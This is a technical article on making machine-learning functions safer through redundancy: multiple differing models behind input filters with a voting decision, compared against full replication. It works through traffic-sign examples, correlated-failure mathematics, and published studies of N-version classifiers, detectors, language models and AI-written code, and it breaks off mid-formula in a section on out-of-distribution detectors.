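# Redundant AI functions with input filters and a voting decision: design, coverage and cost compared with full replication

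## What the pattern consists of and which failures it addresses

Redundancy means giving a system more parts than it needs to do its job, so that it can keep working, or at least stop safely, when one of them fails. Aircraft and railways have relied on it for decades. Engineers can also apply it to an AI function, a machine-learning component that performs one task in a larger system, such as recognising traffic signs. They run several models in parallel, with input filters in front of them and a decision function that compares their outputs. The decision function either issues an answer or abstains, in which case a fallback takes over.

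Traffic signs make a good example because some mistakes about them are much more dangerous than others. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, found that classifiers frequently mistook a "Speed Limit 20" sign for a "Speed Limit 70" sign, and a school crossing for a cycle crossing. Confusing the two crossings does little harm, since both signs alert the driver, but reading 20 as 70 can make the car accelerate to more than three times the limit. So suppose the AI function must not report a wrong speed limit, but may occasionally report nothing.

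An engineer has little means of checking the output of a single classifier. Serban points out in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* that range checks, the usual safeguard on a software output, do not work on a deep neural network whose output is a probability for each of many possible objects. If the classifier misreads a speed limit sign as 70, for example, the value is still a legitimate speed limit, so the engineer needs a second result to compare it with.

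### One image through three blocks

Suppose the camera photographs a 20 sign in low evening sun, and the system has three channels. Each channel is one path through the system, made up of a model and any input filter in front of it.

The input filters act first. One measures exposure and sharpness and rejects the image if it is too poor to use. If the image passes, the first channel takes it unchanged, the second raises the contrast, and the third crops it slightly tighter. The redundant models then each output a class. Gao and colleagues used three image classifiers of different design, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, but any three classifiers that differ in design would work here.

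The decision function comes last. Under the majority rule that Gao and colleagues give, the system outputs a class only if more than half of the models choose it, and otherwise abstains. With three models, two must agree. If the models output 20, 20 and 20, or 20, 70 and 20, the result is 20, which is the correct speed limit. In the second case, the vote masks one model's mistake. If they output 20, 70 and 30, no class has a majority, so the system abstains. It also abstains if the input filter has stopped the image.

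Voting fails when two models wrongly output 70 and the third outputs 20. The decision function accepts 70, which produces an undetected error (some papers call it a false positive). The function only compares outputs and has no access to the real sign, so it cannot determine whether the answer two models agree on is correct.

Abstaining can also discard a correct answer, as it did in the 20, 70, 30 case, where one model was right. Gao and colleagues count this as a major drawback of majority voting and prefer weighted schemes that always return a class. For a function that must not report a wrong limit, giving no answer on one frame may well be better, depending on whether the car can act sensibly without one.

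### Stopping safely, carrying on, and the older forms of redundancy

Serban defines fault tolerance as a system's ability to withstand hazards and keep operating safely, mostly by detecting small defects and recovering from them before they grow into larger failures. Some systems can recover by switching something off to reach a safe state at once, but others have to keep working, at least for a while. Serban gives the example of a car's brakes, which cannot simply stop working but can degrade slowly while the driver finds a safe place to pull over.

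Whether a sign classifier can simply abstain depends on how its output is used. If it only feeds a dashboard display, the display can go blank and the driver can look at the road. If it sets the speed of an automated car, the car is still moving when the classifier abstains, so the designer has to supply a fallback, such as holding the last confirmed limit or slowing down.

Dual modular redundancy (DMR) suits the display. It runs two copies and stops the system when their outputs differ, because a mismatch reveals a fault but not which copy is faulty. Triple modular redundancy (TMR) adds a third copy, so the system can outvote a single faulty copy and continue. Serban describes TMR as the pattern for systems with no safe state.

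Both techniques come from conventional computing, where correct copies produce bit-identical results and any difference counts as an error. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* argues that this test is too strict for functions such as camera-based object detection, where several slightly different outputs can all be correct. Semantic comparison instead treats outputs as equal when they mean the same thing. For example, one channel may give the 20 sign a confidence of 0.93 and another 0.91, but the two outputs agree for the car's purposes.

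A copy of a program protects against damage to the machine, but it contains every mistake the programmers made. N-version programming addresses those mistakes by having separate teams write their own versions from one specification and running the versions together. N-version machine learning uses different models instead of different programs. The approach has been spreading from classifiers to more complicated outputs for some time, and *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes reliability metrics for object detectors built this way.

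Serban argues that redundancy between different designs is impossible in object recognition, because only neural networks are accurate enough for the task and algorithms built from the same constructs have the same weaknesses. "Impossible" seems too strong, since Gao and colleagues found that their three-version system withstood deliberately altered images better than the single models. But the underlying concern is sound. Three networks trained on the same photographs are much less independent than three teams of programmers, and the benefit of voting depends on how independent they are.

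### Four ways to get a wrong speed limit

Doran and Veljanovska (2024) distinguish the dependability of AI models from the dependability of their execution. Hardware faults affect execution. A stray bit flip in the processor's memory or a permanent defect in the chip corrupts the calculation, and a model that would have output 20 outputs 70. A model error occurs on healthy hardware. The processor calculates correctly, but the trained network's result for the input image is still 70.

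The two kinds of failure also fall under different standards. Macher, Akarmazyan and colleagues explain in *Dependable Integration Concepts for Human-Centric AI-based Systems* that ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems but does not adequately address hazards from the performance limits of a system that has no fault. A separate standard, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers those hazards. A safety case built on hardware redundancy alone therefore leaves them unaddressed.

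Two more classes of failure start outside the model. The input may be unsuitable, for example because of glare, fog or a kind of sign missing from the training data, or somebody may have manipulated it. The attacks that Gao and colleagues tried change the image too slightly for a person to notice. Finally, the sensor may fail, for example because mud covers the lens or the camera freezes and keeps sending the same frame.

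Identical copies help with hardware faults but not with the other failures because most deployed classifiers are deterministic once training has ended and the weights no longer change. A deterministic function, as Macher and colleagues put it, always gives the same output for the same input. Let *f* be the trained model and *x* the image of the 20 sign. If *f(x)* is 70, every copy outputs 70 and the comparison passes every time. If *f(x)* is 20 and a bit flip in one processor turns its result into 70, the copies disagree, and the disagreement can only have come from the execution.

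This argument holds only if the copies receive the same image and run on hardware that does not fail together. A disturbance in a shared power supply, for example, can corrupt both calculations at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which several channels fail for a shared reason. If the copies use separate cameras, they receive slightly different images and may disagree where a single image would have caused both to err. This disagreement reveals some model errors, but it results from adding a second camera rather than a second copy.

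| Failure | Identical copies on separate hardware, same image | Different models, same image | Filter that rejects bad inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault in one channel | Reveal it | Usually reveal it, but cannot tell it from an ordinary disagreement | No help |
| Model error | Repeat it | Reveal it unless enough models share the mistake | Helps only if the image is also unusual |
| Unsuitable or manipulated input | Repeat the resulting mistake | Reveal it if the models react differently | Built for this, with misses and false alarms |
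| Sensor failure | Repeat the resulting mistake | Often repeat it | Can catch a dirty lens; needs a time check to catch a frozen frame |

When the channels run identical copies of a model, a mismatch clearly indicates a hardware fault, and the system can restart or retire the faulty unit. Different models sometimes disagree even on healthy hardware. The vote may still mask a bit flip, but a permanent defect can go unnoticed for a long time among the ordinary disagreements, and until someone finds it the system has one fewer working channel.

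Redundancy behind the camera doesn't help when the camera freezes. The last frame may be a sharp, well-exposed picture of a sign that the car passed a kilometre ago, and every model will read it correctly. The remedy is to check the age of the frame or add a second camera.

### Two meanings of "filter"

Some authors use "filter" for a step that rejects inputs, and others use it for a step that alters them. The difference is important enough to give the two steps separate names.

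A gating filter determines whether an image may go on to the model. It can cause an abstention before any model has run. It can fail by stopping a usable image or passing a bad one. The exposure check in the example is a gating filter, and so is out-of-distribution detection, which is meant to recognise inputs far from the training data.

A transforming filter, such as the contrast step or the tighter crop, changes the image in a way that should preserve the right answer. It never abstains. It gives each channel a somewhat different view, so that an image that misleads one model is less likely to mislead the next in the same way. Whether a transformation preserves the right answer depends on the task. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but mirroring a "keep left" sign turns it into "keep right".

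*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) uses "input sanitization" for both filters that reject inputs and filters that transform them. Its example is a vision system that normalises the distribution of pixel values and also rejects images that look manipulated. An engineer can build both but has to test them separately, checking what the rejecting filter lets through and stops, and whether the transforming filter turns right answers into wrong ones. One filter in front of all three channels costs less than three separate filters, but if it damages the image, all three channels receive the damaged image.

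### The pattern in the catalogues

Software architects document recurring solutions as "patterns", each with a name, the problem, the solution and its consequences. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) draws its patterns from 205 academic and 69 non-academic items. Two of them closely resemble the arrangement described here, but neither has an input filter.

Homogeneous redundancy runs several identical AI components, such as two brake-control components, and accepts a result only when they agree. CSIRO's online entry *Homogeneous Redundancy* lists fault tolerance as a benefit, along with greater safety and human control, because a person can review results on which the components disagree. The drawbacks it lists are the extra cost of operating several components and the loss of performance from running them and waiting for consensus.

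CSIRO omits a third, more serious drawback. It recommends the pattern both for faulty or hostile hardware and for an AI component whose uncertainty may lead it to a bad decision. The pattern works for the hardware problem, but it doesn't prevent the bad decision whenever the component is deterministic and the copies share their input, for the reason given above. One of CSIRO's examples, the two AI chips in each Tesla computer that must agree, makes good sense as protection against a chip fault. Lu and colleagues add to the confusion by comparing identical copies to N-version programming, which relies on the versions being different.

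CSIRO's other pattern, the multi-model decision maker, is better suited to model errors. It uses different models for the same task and takes the majority decision, or accepts a result only if all the models agree. According to CSIRO, the patterns differ in level, because this one duplicates models and the other duplicates whole components. For an assessor, it is more useful to distinguish them by whether the redundant parts are different or identical.

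Tukur and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of technical debt, the extra work that early shortcuts cause later, and derived 34 guidelines for AI systems. Their redundancy guideline recommends components that are "identical—or functionally equivalent", but coverage depends on which of the two a team chooses. The guideline describes a backup that takes over when the primary component misbehaves, such as a secondary controller in a smart grid, whereas in a vote all channels contribute to every answer. Separate guidelines cover the other parts of the pattern. Multi-model consensus, monitoring for divergence between components, and input sanitization are listed under security, and out-of-distribution detection is listed under safety. A team that divides its work by these headings could easily assign the gating filter to two groups or to none.

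| Source | Name | What runs | Input filter | What happens to the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIRO | Homogeneous redundancy | Identical components | None | Accept on consensus; otherwise a person may review |
| Lu and colleagues | Multi-model decision maker | Different models | None | Majority or full agreement; a person may decide |
| Tukur and colleagues | Redundancy and failover | Identical or equivalent components | In a separate guideline | Switch to a backup |
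| Tukur and colleagues | Multi-model consensus | Models that differ in architecture, data, features or optimisation | In a separate guideline | Compare; refer outliers to a person |

*Architectural Patterns for Integrating AI Technology into Safety-Critical Systems* (Macher, Seidl and colleagues, 2021), presented at EuroPLoP, a European conference on software patterns, describes two patterns that address other problems. One brings AI into a safety-critical function, and the other uses AI to monitor a system and learn its behaviour while it runs. The paper on integration concepts describes arrangements for much the same two purposes. In one, a conventional, deterministic model checks the AI's output, and in the other, an AI monitors a conventional system. These are monitor-and-backup designs with no voting among AI models.

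*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) offers the closest match to all three blocks. It adopts a generic architecture from a technical report on AI in safety-related systems, with an input guard, a monitor for the AI, and a voting component that combines the AI outputs before they reach the next process. The hydrogen system also has a separate safety function, so that a fault in the guard or the monitor does not affect overall safety.

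### Full replication as the yardstick

Full replication means running the complete AI function two or three times, unchanged, on separate resources and comparing the outputs. It is DMR or TMR applied to the whole component, and is listed in the catalogues as homogeneous redundancy. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) describes the procedure as active replication. All instances receive identical inputs, the system accepts a unanimous result, and a discrepancy triggers a vote. The paper cites the Space Shuttle as a precedent, where four computers ran in step and could vote off one that disagreed. The Shuttle also needed a fifth, independent computer as a backup, because copies of one program cannot outvote a mistake in that program.

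Replication is easy to understand and leaves the model unchanged, but Doran and Veljanovska put its computation at no less than double or triple that of the original. With three channels of equal size, the arrangement with filters and different models also has to run three models, as well as the filters, and the different models must be trained and maintained. It needs less computation than replication only if the extra channels are smaller than the original or run only when needed. Otherwise, the argument for it has to be better coverage, the share of failures of a stated kind that the system detects or masks. Coverage can differ greatly between kinds of failure. For the sign classifier, full replication could detect nearly every bit flip that changes the answer and still report 70 for the same 20 sign every evening.

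## How much voting gains when models fail together

Three different models might catch the evening misreading that three identical copies repeat, depending on how often two of the different models misread the same image. A short calculation shows how sensitive the result is to this rate.

### The vote when failures are independent

If each of three models misreads a sign with probability *p*, the vote counts as failed when two or three are wrong, since there is then no correct majority. This calculation rests on the assumptions that the models are equally accurate, that the decision function never fails, and that the models fail independently, so one model's mistake on an image does not change the chance that another makes a mistake.

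The probability that a particular pair of models is wrong while the third is right is *p × p × (1 − p)*. Three models form three such pairs, which gives *3p²(1 − p)*. All three are wrong with probability *p³*. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

*P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³*

For *p* = 5%, this is 3 × 0.0025 × 0.95 + 0.000125 = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725, or about 0.73%. A single model fails on one image in 20, and the vote fails on about one in 138.

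The 0.73% figure is an upper limit on undetected errors, because the system abstains when two wrong models choose different classes. With traffic signs, the actual rate may not be far below that limit, because mistakes such as reading 20 as 70 follow a pattern and two wrong models may well make the same one.

Voting lowers the failure rate from *p* by *p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)*, which is positive only when *p* is below one half. If the models are usually wrong, the vote fails more often than a single model.

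Voting can also do worse than the best model alone when the models have different failure rates. If one model fails on 1% of images and the other two fail on 10% each, the vote fails on 1.18%, even with independent failures.

### The same vote when half the failures are shared

Now suppose that half of each model's failures have a cause that affects all three models at once. Each model still fails on 5% of images, but on 2.5% of images all three fail together, so the vote fails too.

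On the remaining 97.5% of images the models fail independently, at a rate *q* that must bring each model's total back to 5%. That makes *q* = 0.025 / 0.975 = 2.564%. Putting *q* into the voting formula gives 0.00194, and the total is

0.025 + 0.975 × 0.00194 = 0.0269, or about 2.7%.

Voting now cuts the failure rate by less than half, whereas before it cut the rate by a factor of almost seven. Repeating the same steps with other shared fractions gives the following results.

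| Share of each model's failures common to all three | Vote fails on |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73% of images |
| One tenth | 1.09% |
| One quarter | 1.67% |
| One half | 2.69% |
| All | 5.00% |

If the models share even a tenth of their failures, the vote's failure rate rises by half. Adding models helps little, because the vote's failure rate cannot fall below the rate of shared failures. When half the failures are shared, that rate is 2.5%, so a fourth and fifth model could lower the vote's failure rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

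### Why separately built versions still fail together

Even without a common defect, failures can coincide because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled this for programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, and their model also applies to trained networks.

Imagine every classifier that a team could have trained for the task, and let *θ(x)* be the share of them that misreads image *x*. Averaged over the images the car meets, *θ* equals *p*, the failure rate of a typical model. Now pick two classifiers at random. Both misread image *x* with probability *θ(x)²*, so over all images

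*P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ*

Independent failures would give *p²* alone, with zero variance. Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent if and only if every image is equally difficult, so building the versions separately is not enough to make their failures independent.

In an invented example, 90% of images are easy, with *θ* = 1%, and 10% are hard, such as signs against a low sun, with *θ* = 41%. The average is still 5%. A pair of models fails together on 1.69% of images, compared with 0.25% if failures were independent. Voting cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.03% on the easy images, but only from 41% to 36.6% on the hard ones. Overall, the vote fails on 3.7% of images, five times the rate for independent failures.

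On still harder images, voting makes errors more likely. If 60% of the possible models misread an image, a vote of three gets it wrong 65% of the time and a vote of five 68%. Whether a larger ensemble helps therefore depends on how many such images the system receives.

A project can reduce joint failures by building versions that tend to fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Miller extended the analysis to forced diversity, where a project deliberately builds versions by different methods. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) summarises their argument that such diversity may make multi-version systems more dependable. If methods A and B each have their own *θ*, the chance that both versions fail is *p_A × p_B* plus the covariance of the two difficulties. Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative, which would make joint failure less likely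 than if the versions failed independently.

Suppose type A misreads 41% of the low-sun images and 1% of the rest, and type B misreads 41% of a separate tenth of the images, those taken in rain, and 1% of the rest. Each type still fails on 5% of images overall, but a pair with one model of each type fails together on only 0.09%, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. The difficulty is finding two types of model whose hard images don't overlap.

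### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work among themselves. Each program was a simplified anti-missile system that read radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for every program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared their output with that of a reference program.

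Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed. But programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed at once. The embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle quotes the conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

Knight and Leveson had expected people who solve a difficult problem separately to make mistakes in the same places, such as at boundary conditions. When they asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming replied that a stricter development process would have kept the versions from failing together. That may be true of some projects, but it should be tested on the versions at hand.

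Such a test is feasible for a sign classifier. If models fail independently at a 5% rate, a given pair should both fail on about 25 of 10,000 labelled images, and an engineer can count the joint failures to check. Counting becomes impractical when failures are very rare. If each version fails once in 100,000 inputs, independence predicts one joint failure in ten billion. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

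### What can differ between the channels

An engineer who wants models with different hard images can vary their training data, kind of model, development framework, sensor inputs or hardware. These are the five kinds of dissimilarity listed in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and the car industry. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* adds random initialisation, which means training the same network again from different starting weights. The table shows which shared cause each method can remove and what it leaves in place.

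| What differs | Shared cause it can remove | What the channels still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | Accidents of one training run | Data, labels, architecture, sensor |
| Training data | Corrupt or noisy examples in one dataset | Labelling rules; scenes missing from every dataset |
| Architecture | Weaknesses of one network design | Data, labels, images that are hard for any design |
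| Development framework | Bugs in one software library | Everything the models learned from data |
| Hardware | Faults of one device or chip type | All model errors |
| Sensor | Dirt, glare or failure at one camera | Fog, a hidden or damaged sign, and everything learned |

Retraining a network from a new starting point takes the least effort of the options but removes the fewest shared failures. An experiment with 2 to 30 retrained networks, described later with the system PolygraphMR, shows roughly how much it helps.

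*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* also suggests combining a neural network with a decision tree or a rule-based system. These methods should have different weaknesses. But Delseny and colleagues point out that engineers generally use machine learning where nothing else performs as well, so the other voters are likely to be much less accurate, as in the example with failure rates of 1%, 10% and 10%. A less accurate but very different method may work better as a check on the answer than as an equal voter.

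#### Shared labels

None of the usual ways of diversifying models changes the labels. Suppose the annotators mislabelled a certain kind of 20 sign as 70. Every network trained on those labels will learn the mistake, whatever its architecture or starting weights, and if the dataset is split in half, both halves will contain it.

Delseny and colleagues argue that the training dataset must count as part of the system's specification, since it may be the only record of the intended behaviour. A labelling mistake is then a specification mistake, which N-version programming does not protect against.

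Testing can also miss such a mistake if the same annotators labelled the test images, because a model that repeats their mistake scores as correct. Knight and Leveson acknowledged a similar limitation in their experiment, where a fault common to all 27 programs and the reference program would have gone unnoticed. To find such mistakes, a team needs at least a test set that other people have labelled using a separate set of instructions.

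#### Manipulated inputs that transfer

An image with a small disturbance computed to mislead one network can often mislead other networks for the same task, an effect called transfer. An attacker may therefore need access to only one of the models, or to a substitute trained on similar data, to make the vote produce a wrong result.

Gao and colleagues got better results with three versions on altered images, which suggests that transfer often fails. Still, the failure rates above do not apply to an attack, because they are averages over images from normal driving. An attacker picks the image, and would pick one on which *θ* is high. An attacker who knows all three models can search for a disturbance that works on all of them.

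Different architectures may make that search harder. A second camera helps if the attacker has altered the data from the first, but a sticker on the sign appears in both pictures.

### How often current vision models err together

Error consistency, *κ*, is a common measure of the mistakes two classifiers share. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual images, describes calculating it by taking the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, subtracting the agreement expected by chance at their accuracies, and dividing the difference by the largest possible excess over chance. *κ* is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the models always succeed and fail together.

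Two independent models that are each 95% accurate agree in this sense on 90.5% of images. In the example with half the failures shared, they agree on 95.1%, so *κ* = (0.951 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.49. Because *κ* reflects only whether both models failed, an assessor also has to count how often they gave the same wrong answer to separate undetected errors from abstentions.

Architecture is the form of diversity with the most direct evidence. Machida and colleagues have studied N-version machine learning with two measures of their own. Cov is the share of inputs on which at least one model is right, and Cer is the share on which all are right. No voting rule can recover an answer that no model gave, so Cov is a ceiling for the voted system, and a rule that never discards a unanimous answer cannot fall below Cer. (Cov is a property of the set of models. Coverage in the sense used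 elsewhere here also depends on the decision function.)

Nagao and Machida adapt both measures to object detectors in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. Because a detector has to find several objects in one image, they count each object separately. They tested seven detectors on images from a driving simulator. YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, both from the YOLO family, reached a Cov of 0.84, while FCOS and SSD, which have unrelated designs, reached 0.93. The share of detections that both models got wrong was thus about 16% for the YOLO pair and 7% for FCOS and SSD, even though SSD had the lowest accuracy of the five detectors scored individually.

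A high Cov did not guarantee a good vote. Nagao and Machida started with YOLOv8n and added the four detectors of other designs one by one, and Cov kept rising, from 0.81 to 0.96. They also scored the combined output by mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, where 1 is perfect. When they kept the objects that at least half of the detectors had found, the score peaked at 0.609 with four detectors and fell to 0.559 with five. The best single detector scored 0.588, so the best of these votes gained 0.021, while the vote of five did worse than that detector alone.

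Adding cameras gave even worse results. With one detector and five cameras mounted up to 60 cm to either side of the centre, Cov rose to 0.90 but the voted score fell from 0.522 to 0.374. The off-centre views were individually much less accurate, partly because Nagao and Machida scored them against the objects visible from the centre camera. The result is a reason to avoid adding poor views to a vote, but it is weaker evidence about a second camera that compensates when the first fails.

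Some errors persist whichever architecture is used. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of classifier, from a random forest to recent neural networks, to recognise land cover in an aerial image with 204 colour bands. They trained each from five random starting points. All ten classifiers misclassified 1,156 of the 39,191 test pixels (3%) in all five runs. If each classifier independently misclassified a fifth of the pixels, all ten would be wrong on about one pixel in ten million, even in a single run.

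In one run, 83% of the wrong answers on pixels that every classifier missed involved mistaking one particular class for another. Faghih and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the two classes look too similar for any of the designs to separate. Their images show farmland from the air, but a distant road sign that covers only a few pixels may pose the same problem. A better camera or more frames would help there, whereas another model would have no more information than the existing ones.

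Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, can give different output from run to run, so repeated runs of one model could in principle correct each other. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six current models each tried three times to follow tangled coloured paths through the same images. Agreement between runs of the same model (*κ*) ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence of eight colours in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Running such a model three times catches some chance errors, but most of its failures recur.

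### How often language models err together

The evidence for language models covers many more systems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

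Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more in their errors. More accurate models did too, even across companies and architectures. This is a problem for voting systems, because their designers would naturally choose the most accurate models available.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds the same pattern in forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of three models from different companies had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, whereas those of human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

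In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this to correlated errors. Weaker models probably contributed too, since the vote gave all 15 equal weight.

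These exact figures do not apply to sign classifiers, because language models learn from largely overlapping text and multiple-choice questions supply wrong answers they can agree on. But networks trained on the same set of sign photographs also share training data, so they may also fail together.

### Two studies of programs written by AI

In 2026, two groups revisited N-version programming, this time with AI systems writing the programs. The finished programs ran as ordinary software, with no models voting at run time. The studies are useful here because they measure how much voting helps when the versions' authors have much in common.

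Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs on their own. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of the programs never failed and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

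Majority voting within each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs reduced the mean number of failures from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the groups never failed.

The published counts fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and two others both fail on another ten. In that case, about 157 of the average program's 387 failures come from the shared 419 inputs, and nearly all the other 230 come from faults that no second program has. Voting removes practically all of the 230 but lowers the 157 only to 131, because almost a third of the triples contain at least two of the 18 programs and therefore fail on all 419 inputs. The worst program accounts for more than 200 of the 230, so much of the improvement in the mean comes from outvoting that one program.

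Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The most widespread fault, found in many programs, was to use the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The fault appeared in all three programming languages and with several agents.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, offer a measure that also suits other kinds of vote. Redundancy effectiveness is the gain that voting achieved, divided by the gain it would have achieved if the versions had failed independently:

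*effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability with independent failures − average reliability of its members)*

An effectiveness of 1 means that voting improved accuracy as much as it would if the members failed independently, and 0 means that it brought no improvement. In the sign example with half the failures shared, each member is right on 95% of images and the vote on 97.31%. With independent failures the vote would be right on 99.275%, so the effectiveness is 2.31 / 4.275, or 0.54. In the example with easy and hard images, it is 0.31.

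Nogueira and colleagues had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and counted a solution as reliable only if it passed every test. Average reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for votes of three and 0.91 for votes of five. Voting achieved less than half of the possible gain, with an effectiveness of 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five.

Effectiveness depended heavily on how the versions differed. Three versions from one model had an effectiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.44 when they came from at least two models. Mixing programming languages helped less, and varying the wording of the request made almost no difference. The best pair of models, whose errors were the least correlated, reached 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five.

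Nogueira and colleagues found that failures were less correlated among the stronger models than among the weaker ones. Kim and colleagues found the opposite, but they measured whether two wrong models chose the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same tests more often than chance predicts. A team has to measure both for a new set of models.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different symptoms often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most made the same reasoning error about the input. Versions that rarely fail together on the test set can therefore seem more different than they are, and may fail together on other inputs.

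No combination of models in the study beat the best single one. The most reliable pair reached 0.97, but its stronger member alone reached 0.98. Comparing the vote only with the average of the individual models would miss this, so the strongest single model belongs in the comparison too.

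## Choosing the input filters

Besides using different models, an engineer can change their inputs. Gating filters stop images that the models are likely to misread, and transforming filters give each channel its own version of the images that pass.

### How a gating filter can fail

A gating filter computes a score for the image and compares it with a threshold. A false alarm stops an image that the models would have read correctly, which reduces availability because the car gets no speed limit from that frame. A miss lets a bad image through, which reduces safety because the models may then give the same wrong answer. Moving the threshold to reduce one type of error increases the other.

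Teams often set the threshold by the false-alarm rate, because they have many ordinary images and few bad ones. They run the filter on several thousand usable images from the conditions the car will meet and choose a threshold that rejects, say, 2% of them. They then count misses on separate sets of images with fog, glare and unknown signs, because a filter that catches nearly all the fog may miss most unknown signs.

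When unsuitable images are rare, a filter with a false-alarm rate of 2% can produce mostly false alarms. If one image in 1,000 is unsuitable and the filter catches 90% of those, then out of 100,000 images it stops 90 bad ones and 1,998 good ones, so about 96% of its alarms are false. At 30 frames a second, it stops a good image about 36 times a minute. Scattered false alarms do little harm, since a sign stays in view for many frames. But false alarms tend to come in runs, for example throughout a tunnel, and the car may then pass a sign without reading it.

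The models may get an unusual image right, and they get many ordinary ones wrong, so the team should also count how many wrong answers the filter prevents.

### Range and quality checks

The simplest gating filters measure properties of the picture or the data stream, such as the share of pixels that are fully black or white, the contrast between neighbouring pixels (which blur reduces), or the age of the frame. Some thresholds follow from the camera's specification. A camera that takes 30 frames a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, so if the newest frame is 100 milliseconds old, something is wrong.

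A faulty camera may put a new time stamp on an old frame, which defeats the age check. The filter should therefore compare pixels too. Sensor noise makes two genuine frames differ slightly even when the car is standing still, so an exact repeat suggests a frozen camera.

These checks need little computation, and an assessor can see why they rejected an image. However, they miss any sharp, well-exposed image of something the models never learned.

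### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution detector estimates how much an input differs from the training data. In *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications*, Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay (2024) review the main methods and judge which could be used in a vote among detectors.

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness | Suitable for a vote, according to Pitale and colleagues |
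|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | The largest class probability | Can be high for unfamiliar inputs | No |
| Temperature scaling | The same, after dividing the class scores by a constant | Needs tuning; can still be overconfident | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the typical values for a class | Extra computation and memory | No |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits separate the input from the rest | False alarms; weak on local outliers | Yes |
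| Local outlier factor | How sparse the data are around the input, compared with around its neighbours | Extra computation; gives no reason for the alarm | Yes |
| Reject class | Probability of an added "none of these" output | Needs assumptions about outliers and changes to training | Yes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Variation over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off | Needs tens or hundreds of runs | Perhaps |

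Softmax turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities. These add up to 1 over the sign classes it was trained on, so a sign outside those classes still gets a "most likely" class, sometimes with a high probability.

An isolation forest can work on the image itself or on activations, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute from it. Each tree in the forest picks a feature at random, splits the data at a random value, and repeats this until the input is alone. Unusual inputs need fewer splits. The score is

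*s = 2^(−h / c(n))*, with *c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n*

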